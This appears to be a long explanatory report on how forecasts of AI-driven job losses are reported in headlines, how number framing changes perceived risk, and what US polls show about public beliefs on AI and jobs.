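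The "one in seven" figure is less closely connected to AI. Employers think that if the world's workforce were 100 people, 64 would need training by 2032 and 14 of those would be unlikely to get it. The Forum said these workers "risk being left behind", and Gibson's headline presented that risk as a certainty. Workers who miss out on training don't necessarily lose their jobs, but the Forum's 2025 press release had already converted the equivalent figure, 11 in 100, into more than 120 million workers at medium-term risk of redundancy. That is more than the 92 million jobs it expected employers to displace for any reason.

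### Ten million Americans

Critics can fairly blame the Forum's publicity for some of the confusion, but Karger and colleagues stated the main qualification to their survey clearly. Their unconditional forecasts were close to existing trends, and the loss of 10 million jobs was forecast under a scenario of rapid AI progress. Human Resources Director still put the number in its headline, *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, followed by the words "economists warn".

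| Detail | Study | Sentence in the abstract with the 10 million | Headline | Article below the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if AI advances rapidly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 14% chance of that by 2030 | Yes | No | No | Yes, near the end |
| Losses by 2050 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wide range of forecasts in that scenario | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The abstract by Karger and colleagues kept the condition but separated the 10 million figure from its probability, and the headline then dropped the condition. The word "warn" also changed the meaning, because the economists had been answering a question about what would follow from a scenario that most of them thought unlikely.

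The article was careful about most of this. It contrasted what economists expected with what they feared, and reported that they predicted no catastrophe in their unconditional forecasts. But it attributed the fall in labor force participation in those forecasts partly to automation. That may be right, though the researchers didn't report it as a finding.

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* included the same chart of a "participation cliff" under a much calmer headline. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) mentioned the scenario in its text but not in its headline.

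Another error made the losses look smaller. A summary thread quoted in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, kept the condition of rapid progress but equated a participation rate of 55% with 10 million fewer jobs. The fall to 55% is about 19 million people, and respondents attributed only about half of it, the 10 million, to AI.

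### Headlines that reassure

InvestmentNews chose the better summary of what economists expect, since its headline reflects their overall best guess. But a reassuring headline can leave out a probability just as an alarming one can, and readers who saw only this one wouldn't know that the same economists gave a 14% chance to a future in which labor force participation might fall below half of adults.

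Good news about particular firms needs similar care. Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, reported for TechRadar that employment at heavy users of AI rose by around 10% in their first two years of adoption. That figure alone can't show that AI created the jobs. Growing companies may be more likely to buy new technology, and if these firms had been growing by 6% a year before they adopted AI, a 10% rise over two years would be a slowdown:

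1.06 × 1.06 ≈ 1.12, or 12%.

The new staff could also have come from competitors that shrank, in which case the economy gained no jobs. The study by Denmark's central bank compared firms with their own earlier trends and found that adopters fell behind. Hale's headline at least attributed the finding to a report rather than presenting it as a fact about the whole economy.

Fortune's headline about the Yale report described the national data reasonably well, but people can easily turn "the data isn't showing it" into "it isn't happening", which national totals can't establish.

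Writers can also reassure readers by setting up a claim that is easy to reject. In the MoneyWeek article *Will AI really wipe out all our jobs?*, Watkins (2026) asked whether fears of mass unemployment were overdone. Almost any economist would say that AI won't wipe out all jobs soon, but a reader who agrees can still have good reason to worry about the loss of 10 million jobs, or of their own.

### What a count of articles can't show

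Content analysis can show what journalists printed, but not what readers came to believe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, therefore distinguishes studies of what AI news contains from studies of its effects on audiences.

Researchers who code news articles usually give each one equal weight, though one may have had five million readers and another five thousand. Even good readership data wouldn't show whether coverage makes people worry about their jobs. If readers of grim newspapers were more worried, the newspapers might have frightened them, or worried people might have chosen those newspapers. Editors may also print what they think an anxious audience wants.

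What people learn from an article depends heavily on whether they read past the headline. A researcher classifying news coverage who read the whole Human Resources Director article would find the scenario, its probability, the date and the reassuring baseline, and might well class it as balanced, but someone who saw only the headline would learn only that economists were warning about 10 million Americans. To find out what readers believed afterwards, researchers would have to ask them, preferably after randomly assigning them to see the headline or the full article.

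## How does the way a number is written change the risk people see?

For more than forty years, psychologists have run experiments that give different groups the same fact in different words and compare their answers. Most of these experiments concern disease or accidents, some concern unemployment, and one set of seven concerns a forecast of jobs lost to AI. Wording often changes how much risk people see, but researchers disagree about why, and some of the effects may come from readers misunderstanding the numbers.

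### Unemployed or employed

The best-known experiment on gain and loss wording is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and about 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same programs described by deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. Only 22% took it.

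People tend to avoid gambles when they are thinking about gains and accept them when they are thinking about losses. Some critics reply that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" can be read as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. If people read them that way, it is sensible to prefer different options.

Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, tested a similar change of wording on economic policy. Respondents chose between a program that would bring 10% unemployment and 12% inflation and one that would bring 5% unemployment and 17% inflation. About 64% chose the program with less unemployment. When the question gave employment rates instead, 90% and 95%, support for that program fell to 46%.

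| Wording | Lower-inflation program | Higher-inflation program | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share unemployed | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
| Share employed | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 90 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.95 |

In a workforce of 100 million, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% and a fall in employment from 95% to 90% both mean that 5 million more people are out of work. But the first change doubles a number while the second reduces one by about a twentieth, and people respond partly to the ratio. A newspaper could truthfully report either that AI would double unemployment or that 90% of workers would still have jobs.

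The ratio can be more useful than the 5 million figure. An office that pays unemployment benefits would have twice as many claims to handle, while a tax office would lose about 5% of its wage earners. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI probably needs both the ratio and the count.

The employment wording has another trap, because official statistics don't usually define the employment rate as 100% minus the unemployment rate. In November 2026, 4.0% of the US labor force was unemployed, so 96% had work. But only 61.8% of people aged 16 and over were in the labor force, so about 59% of that population had work:

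0.618 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59.

A reader who sees "59% employed" and takes the other 41% to be unemployed would be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Counts, percentages and forgotten denominators

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. Among those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence after release, 21% refused. Among those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The usual explanation is that a percentage is abstract, while a count makes people picture 20 violent men.

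Counts can also lead people to neglect the denominator. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, though the first risk is about half the second.

If people overlook the denominator in job forecasts, totals in the millions will frighten them more than the equivalent percentages. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, for example, employers expected AI to displace 9 million jobs, about 0.8% of the jobs covered, and most newspapers would print the 9 million. Readers could also think the danger had grown when a new survey had only covered more jobs.

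This is an extrapolation, since losing a job is different from dying and the clinicians were judging one man they might release. Percentages are not necessarily neutral either, because a small one can make a large harm look trivial. The next experiments suggest that people sometimes reason better with counts.

### Listing the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposed that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Spelling out the possibilities a description contains, or "unpacking" it, generally makes the event seem more probable because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked. Job losses from AI may therefore seem more likely when a headline lists offices, shops, banks and warehouses than when it mentions only jobs.

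In one of their studies, students estimated the probability that a person had died of natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The parts can't be more probable than the whole, so at least one set of answers was wrong. The gap was smaller, 56% for the whole against 67% for the parts, when students estimated shares of a year's deaths instead. People seem to judge the parts and the whole more consistently when they think about a population than about one person.

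Unpacking a risk into its details doesn't always make it seem more likely. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. Longer descriptions are harder to take in, and people seemed to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. By 2026 most readers could probably name a few jobs that AI threatens, so a list may not remind them of any they had overlooked.

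Giving each part of a risk its own percentage can also make the whole risk seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also read how much of the 58% came from each species of flea, in shares of 7% to 10%, judged infection less likely, on average. Karmarkar and Kupor call this the unlikelihood effect and found it in 13 experiments. Their explanation is that a series of small percentages prompts people to think "unlikely" several times.

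### Seven experiments on AI unemployment

Wu and colleagues borrowed this method, including the 58% figure. In their first experiment, 322 Chinese adults read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group read only the total. A second group read a factor frame, which listed logistics, manufacturing, education and arts, office administration, sales and financial management, and noted that some of the replaced jobs would be in other industries. A third group read a probability frame, which gave a percentage for each listed industry.

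Participants then rated how likely AI unemployment was, from 0 to 100, and how much of a threat AI was, on ten items scored from 1 to 7. The probability frame, which used percentages, produced lower scores on both measures. The group that saw the plain total and the group that saw the list of industries did not differ reliably on either, so this experiment did not support the common idea that naming industries frightens people.

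Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the list had no effect. The figure of 58% may have anchored everyone's answers, or participants may already have read so much about ChatGPT that they learned nothing new from a list of industries. The second explanation would fit Redden and Frederick's results.

The other six experiments compared only the factor and probability frames.

| Experiment | Participants | What it added | Threat, factor frame | Threat, probability frame |
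|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | Questions about familiarity with algorithms | 4.86 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 266 | Only two groups of industries, with shares of 28% and 30% | 4.71 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 268 | A higher total, 59%, in the probability frame | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 264 | A test of tolerance of ambiguity | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| 6 | 261 | Questions about support for AI research | 4.59 | 3.95 |
| 7 | 260 | Advice to a friend looking for work | 4.39 | 3.93 |

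The difference averages half a point on the seven-point scale. It is consistent, and it remained in Experiment 3, which replaced the string of single-digit shares with two large ones, for the service industry and for everything else. This weakens the explanation that small percentages make people think "unlikely", though 28% and 30% are still well below one half.

Experiment 4 has the most quotable result, because people who read that AI would replace 59% of jobs were less alarmed than people who read 58%. But each person saw only one number, and hardly anyone would react differently to one extra percentage point. The difference in perceived threat between the groups was almost the same as in Experiment 3, where both groups read 58%, so Experiment 4 mostly repeats Experiment 3.

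In Experiment 6, participants who read the probability frame also gave more support to AI research, 5.25 against 4.68. In Experiment 7, participants rated how strongly they would recommend ten occupations to a friend or relative. The probability frame raised the average for five occupations highly exposed to AI, such as insurance sales and administrative work, from 3.17 to 3.70. It lowered the average for five less exposed ones, such as interior design and fitness training, from 5.08 to 4.85. Participants still preferred the less exposed jobs, but the gap narrowed from 1.91 points to 1.15. If real career advice shifted like this, a few percentages in a news story could affect what young people train for.

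### Why did the percentages reassure people?

Wu and colleagues argue that readers add up the items in a plain list, as if each industry were further evidence, but average the items in a list with percentages. An average of 8% feels smaller than a total of 58%, so unemployment caused by AI seems less likely and AI seems less threatening. Their data support only part of this explanation. In Experiments 2 to 5, the difference in perceived likelihood accounted statistically for between about a sixth and just under half of the difference in threat. Most of the effect came from something else, or from something the likelihood question did not capture.

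That question also had no correct answer in the AI experiments, as it did in the flea experiment, where 58% is the probability of infection. In the AI experiments, 58% is the forecast share of jobs lost, and a person could think a loss of that size has a 5% chance of happening or a 95% chance. Participants gave answers close to the number they had just read, such as 61 with the factor frame and 56 with the probability frame in Experiment 5. Many may have been trying to repeat the forecast rather than judge whether to believe it.

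The wording of the percentages is a more serious problem. In the probability frame of the English text, which is a machine translation, about 8% of the jobs replaced by AI will come from logistics, 7% from manufacturing, and so on. Shares of the jobs replaced should add up to 100%, but these seven add up to 58%, so they make sense only as shares of all jobs. The Chinese sentence may be clearer. Another example in the paper avoids the problem by having AI replace 77% of jobs, "including service (24%), manufacturing (26%), and agriculture (27%)".

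If participants read something like the English version, they could have understood "8% from logistics" in at least three ways.

| Reading | What happens in logistics | What the shares imply in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of all jobs | Jobs equal to 8% of the whole economy go | 58% of all jobs |
| 8% of the jobs replaced | 8% of 58%, or 4.6% of all jobs | 58% of 58%, or 34% of all jobs |
| 8% of logistics jobs | One logistics worker in twelve is replaced | Under 10% of all jobs |

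Only the first row fits the forecast, but the second is closest to the English wording. A participant who followed that wording and felt less threatened was responding sensibly to a smaller number.

This kind of confusion appeared in the original flea experiments. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and found that most people gave answers close to the total whether or not they had seen the shares, but a small group gave very low answers that pulled the average down. When they repeated the experiment and asked people to explain their answers, participants who mentioned the 58% showed no unlikelihood effect, while those who didn't showed a very large one. Some participants had averaged the shares instead of adding them.

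Ingendahl and colleagues then tried to help people understand the percentages. Without help, the effect was 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Adding a pie chart cut it to 0.23, and having people first add up percentages in a similar problem about car ownership removed it. In other scenarios, the same aids reduced the effect without removing it. Giving the shares as counts of people instead of percentages also reduced the effect without removing it, which fits the finding that people handle parts and wholes better when they think about a population.

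The same thing could explain much of the result for AI. In Experiment 5, the average likelihood rating was 61.25 with the factor frame and 56.42 with the probability frame. Suppose ten readers in eleven gave the same answers as the factor-frame group, and the eleventh averaged the seven shares and answered 8.3:

(10 × 61.25 + 8.3) ÷ 11 ≈ 56.4.

A rough check suggests that a confused minority of readers explains part of the gap and that a milder shift among the others probably explains the rest. One confused reader in eleven would be enough to produce the whole gap, but the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, would then have been about 21 points. It was 18, compared with 16 for the factor frame.

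### How far to trust the AI experiments

In Experiment 5, the probability frame lowered threat by 0.66 points among people with a high tolerance of ambiguity, meaning those who are comfortable with uncertain or conflicting information. It made no significant difference among people with a low tolerance. The paper's abstract and discussion describe this correctly, but its conclusion states the reverse. The evidence that the two groups differ is fairly weak (p = 0.029 in one sample), and participants answered the tolerance questions after reading the forecast, which could have influenced their answers.

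The discussion of Experiment 6 contains a similar mistake about support for AI research. It limits the effect to industries named in the forecast, but support rose about as much for industries the forecast left out, from 4.36 to 4.80.

The seven experiments recruited 1,907 participants through Credamo, a Chinese online survey platform, for small payments. Their average age was around 30, and most were women. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than the average worker, and participants answered minutes after reading one short text. These limits don't rule out the effect, but they make its size among newspaper readers hard to guess. The work circulated as a preprint in May 2024, and no independent team appears to have repeated it with a forecast about AI.

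The threat scale is also less relevant to jobs than the study's title suggests. Its items cover, for example, whether AI endangers human safety and whether recent advances challenge the essence of humanity. None of the researchers' examples is about employment, and they did not ask participants how likely they were to lose their own job. The experiments are evidence of how people feel toward AI after reading an unemployment forecast, and only indirectly of how worried they are about work.

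Whether the probability frame made people worry too little depends on the forecast, and Wu and colleagues invented theirs. They chose 58% because it lay between published estimates of 51% for the United States and 77% for China, which they describe as shares of positions that AI will replace. The 51% appears to be McKinsey's figure for the share of work activities that existing technology could automate, which would make it a measure of exposure. Forecasters don't expect job losses anywhere near 58% by 2033, so participants who felt less threatened may have been closer to a reasonable view, but only because of how the number was written. The same percentages would be just as reassuring in a credible forecast.

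### Giving a range instead of one number

Every wording so far presents the figure as exact. Statisticians could give a range instead, but they and journalists often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 5,780 people in five experiments, several of them about British unemployment.

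In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom as 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The averages below cover all three topics, and higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust.

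| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but did not significantly reduce their trust. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by a smaller amount. When the researchers pooled their first four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number but made no difference to trust in the people who produced it. That slight fall is not obviously a bad result, since a number that could be wrong by 71,000 deserves a little less trust than an exact one.

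Journalists more often use a single word, such as "estimated" or "around". In two later experiments, adding one of those words made readers no more aware of uncertainty than the number alone did. The phrase "an estimated 92 million jobs" therefore probably does very little to warn readers that the figure is uncertain.

Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on BBC News website readers in October 2019. The site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version added that the true rate was between 3.7% and 4.1%. The 1,531 survey respondents saw the figure as slightly more uncertain when it came with the range (3.56 versus 3.31) but trusted it just as much. The range was worth including because it showed that a rise of 0.1 points was too small to be sure about.

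Showing a range around a figure can improve people's understanding of its uncertainty as well as their awareness of it. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, ran two trials with representative samples of British adults, over 3,000 in 2018 and over 4,000 in 2020. The trials used official first estimates of economic growth, which statisticians revise for years afterwards. Most people already knew that such figures were uncertain, but many badly misjudged how large the revisions might be.

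The typical revision is modest. Galvão and Mitchell used a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so a first estimate of 1.5% has roughly a two-in-three chance of being revised to between 0.7% and 2.3%. People who saw the uncertainty in numbers gave more realistic answers than those who saw it in words, and they trusted the statistics office no less. The benefit was greater for people who already knew something about the economy and trusted the office. Printing a range may therefore least help the readers who are most likely to misjudge the number.

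These figures all describe the present or the recent past, but most of the alarming numbers about AI describe the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of estimate in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, a set of studies that began with an international survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19. Numerical ranges slightly lowered trust in the figures but not in their source, and the pattern was much the same for current and future cases. Vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust more, though this varied between countries.

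Ranges for AI and jobs, however, would be far wider than the BBC's, which ran from 3.7% to 4.1%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of the research, reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. If so, a forecaster who gave a falsely narrow range for job losses would seem more reliable than one who gave an honest, wide range.

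Readers may not notice how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues tried ranges half as wide and twice as wide as the real range, and the width made no significant difference to how uncertain the unemployment figure seemed. People given only a minimum and a maximum may not know whether the gap between them is large. A forecaster who prints a wide range probably has to explain in words what each end would mean.

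## What do people believe about AI and jobs, and where do those beliefs come from?

Most Americans expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, and the share who expect this has grown since 2024. Far fewer think they will lose their own job. Pollsters word their questions differently, so an apparent trend between two polls may reflect the wording rather than a change in opinion. Polls also show what people believe more reliably than why they believe it, and researchers have only partial evidence on how much these beliefs come from using AI, from the news or from politics.

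### More jobs or fewer

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. About 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and 5% expected more.

Quinnipiac University's pollsters, who telephone people at random, asked whether advances in AI were likely to bring a decrease, an increase or little difference in "the number of job opportunities for people". They gave no time span. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov (2026) and CBS News (2026) asked about the number of jobs in the United States and also gave no time span.

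| Poll | Time span | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | None | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | None | 65% | 18% | 17% | Not reported |
| YouGov, February 2026 | None | 63% | 7% | 12% | About 18% |

CBS News found more than twice as many optimists as YouGov, most likely because its results have no "not sure" category. The CBS figures for the three answers are 2, 11 and 5 points higher than YouGov's, which adds up to the 18% of YouGov respondents who chose none of the three. If unsure people had to choose, most of them seem to have chosen "increase". Opinion could also have shifted between February and May, although YouGov's result had barely moved since September 2025.

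The time span a poll asks about seems to matter less. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, a larger share than Pew found when it asked about twenty years.

None of these pollsters asked how many jobs would be lost. A person who expects employment to halve counts toward the 71%, and so does an executive who expects a fall of 0.7%, the average in the company survey described earlier. The 71% therefore can't show whether the public is too worried.

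In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create jobs. Both questions are about the whole economy, though Berkowitz described the difference as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and individually. The two answers are compatible, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also predicted faster growth and lower labor force participation if AI progressed rapidly.

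Pessimism has grown fastest among young adults. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew researchers McClain and Park (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. The best evidence of harm so far is also for young workers in exposed occupations, so their pessimism may be partly justified.

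### From the country to one's own job

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. But the figure was 24% in 2023, so the rise over three years is only six points (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

The share of workers who tell Gallup they worry that technology will make their job obsolete has followed a similar path. It was 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that it is now 27%, up seven points in the past year, which implies 20% in 2025. A headline about the past year makes the rise look steeper than one about the past three years.

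Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who commented on the poll, said people seemed readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. That may be true, but the gap between 70% and 30% doesn't prove it, and neither did the similar gap that Ford analyzed. Most workers can correctly expect that there will be fewer jobs and that they will keep their own.

Questions about households produce figures in between. In June 2026, 53% of 4,531 adults told Reuters and the pollster Ipsos that they worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A household question covers more jobs than a question about one's own, and a retired person can worry about a daughter's job. If 30% of workers had cause to worry and every household had two workers, about half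 of all households would contain at least one such worker:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

The result also depends on which answers count as worried. When YouGov (2026) asked in May about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. A newspaper could truthfully report that about a quarter, half or three-quarters of Americans were worried.

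The total used for a percentage matters here too. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), 23% of adults were concerned about AI taking their job in 2026. But 28% of the sample didn't work. Among those who did, the share was about 32%:

23.1 ÷ (100 − 28.1) ≈ 32%.

Verasight asked about a single year, while Gallup asked workers how likely their job was to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation or AI. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that only about 19% thought this at least somewhat likely in early 2026. A job that disappears within one year also disappears within five, so Gallup's share should be larger than Verasight's, but it is smaller. This is probably because Verasight asked whether people were concerned and Gallup asked how likely the loss was, and people can be concerned about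 something they consider improbable.

Some survey questions make it hard to say you're not concerned. In an August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos poll (Reuters, 2025), 71% of respondents said they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". "Too many" implies that the outcome is bad, so someone who thought it very unlikely could still say yes. A Blue Rose Research (2026) question had the same problem, with 79% saying they were concerned about young people having fewer job opportunities because of AI.

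### The average worker's 20%

Hartley and colleagues asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years, and avoided the word "concerned". They surveyed 25,146 people online in the United States in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, including about 7,500 who used generative AI at work. The 20% average reported earlier combines an average of 25% among workers who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't.

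Few workers are close to these averages. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%. The typical non-user therefore sees little danger, and the remaining 47% must see a great deal. Depending on whether the low answers were nearer 0% or 5%, the others averaged between 33% and 38%:

(18 − 0.53 × 5) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 33, and 18 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 38.

Some of the high answers may be noise. People sometimes say 50% when they mean they have no idea, and someone who picked numbers at random would also average 50%. If one respondent in twenty did either, they would account for 2.5 of the 20 points. Hartley and colleagues used attention checks, which should have removed some of these people.

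The figure for non-users is also based on less data than the size of the survey suggests. The researchers left the question out of the first wave. In the next four waves they asked only people who used AI at work, and they first asked everyone else in March 2026. The March questionnaire ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

As a forecast, 20% is very high. It would mean about 33 million Americans losing their jobs to generative AI in two years, more than four times the number the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025. That would require AI to improve, and firms to adopt it, much faster than most forecasters expect.

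Hartley and colleagues conclude that the 20% slightly exceeds workers' risk of losing a job for any reason over two years. Their own figures don't support this. They put the actual rate of job loss at 16% a year, which would come to about 29% over two years if each year's risk were independent:

1 − 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 29%.

Workers' fear of AI would then equal about two-thirds of the total risk, which is still implausibly large.

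Hartley and colleagues also compared these fears with job data. They found no statistically significant fall in vacancies or rise in layoffs in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, and wrote in their abstract that the fears "are not borne out". It is too early to conclude that, because their job data end in 2025 and the workers surveyed in March 2026 were thinking about the period up to March 2028. In their conclusion, they are more careful and concede that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their experience.

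### Does using AI make people afraid?

Hartley and colleagues think that workers come to fear AI by using it and seeing what it can do. Among people who used it at work, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher, after adjusting for broad occupational group, age, gender, race and education. More fearful users were more likely than less fearful ones to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). On this account, watching AI write working code makes it look more like a replacement and less like a helper than drafting letters with it does.

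That is plausible, but the survey compares different people, so it can't rule out other explanations. Frightened workers may use AI more to keep up. An employer in trouble may push its staff to use AI while preparing to cut jobs, which would give heavy users good reason to worry regardless of what they had seen AI do. Hartley and colleagues raise this possibility in their analysis of vacancies, and it applies equally to fear. People who follow news about AI may also use it more and worry more.

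The differences between occupations don't fit well with the theory that people fear for their jobs because they watch AI do their core work. Software developers should be the clearest case, but those who used AI put their risk at 26%, barely above the 25% average for all users. More fearful users were also more likely to use AI for equipment maintenance, which is hard to explain as a chatbot taking over the job.

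Gallup surveyed the same panel of workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. Using these data, Makridis found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as people who used it a few times a month or year. The link between frequent use and fear was 11.1 points weaker among those who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing, and this held when he compared the same workers over time.

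Workers' fear may depend on what they think their employer will do with AI as well as on what AI can do. Makridis concludes that good managers can reduce this fear. But Gallup sells management advice, and workers may also feel uncared for when their employer is about to cut staff. In that case, the planned cuts would cause both the fear and the feeling of being uncared for.

Whichever explanation is right, using AI at work can't account for most of the fear. If the users in Hartley's survey had been no more afraid than the non-users, the overall average would have been 18% instead of 20%. Some non-users have tried AI at home, but many must have formed their beliefs from what they heard or read.

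### Stories, the news and a weak job market

In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios cautioned that the actual share of job losses from AI was probably smaller. But the poll is compatible with a much smaller share, because many people can know the same laid-off worker. If 3% of workers had lost a job to AI, as in Dixon's poll, a person who knew ten workers would have about a one-in-four chance of knowing at least one of them:

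1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

If the true share were 1%, someone would need to know roughly 31 workers to have the same chance. This calculation assumes the losses are spread evenly, which they aren't, but it shows how a rare event can become familiar. People who judge the danger by how often they hear about it will overestimate it.

Polls can't isolate the effect of news, but the timing of a rise in concern about AI suggests news may have contributed. The share of people who told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from about 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Few people could have lost a job to generative AI in those eight months, so most of the rise must have come from news, conversation or trying a chatbot. The question covers much more than jobs, though, and experiments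 that randomly assign messages are a better test of the effect of news.

A weak job market may be another source of these beliefs. Brown and Rothschild (2026) report in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that 48% of US adults in the fall of 2026 were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, the highest share since Pew began asking. They suggest that fear of AI may be damaging confidence in the job market. The influence could also run the other way, if people who can't find work, or know someone who can't, blame AI. Concern had already risen from 27% in July 2022 to 40% in September 2024, when employers were attributing very few layoffs to AI, so weak hiring better explains that part of the rise.

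### Four views of what AI does to an economy

Most of this evidence is American. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI in general is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison of beliefs about jobs, using a November 2023 survey of 3,031 Canadians and 3,025 Americans.

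Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and then predicted how profits, demand, product quality, prices, workers' skills, inequality, wages and hiring would change if a company adopted this kind of AI. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and settled on four groups.

| Group | Share | Typical view of AI |
|---|---|---|
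| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, and makes products worse and dearer |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

Even the Complementers tended to expect less hiring, so a pollster who asked only whether AI would mean fewer jobs would group many of them with the Substituters, although the two groups disagree about what AI does to workers who keep their jobs.

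Substituters and Complementers also prefer different policies. Respondents could choose up to three from a list of ten, and regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing or regulating AI and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining and, less predictably, restricting trade. The study can't show that people's theories of AI determine their politics, because someone who already wanted less immigration might adopt a gloomy view of AI that supports that preference.

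Substituters were more common in Canada than in the United States. They were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in Canada and for Donald Trump in the United States in 2020.

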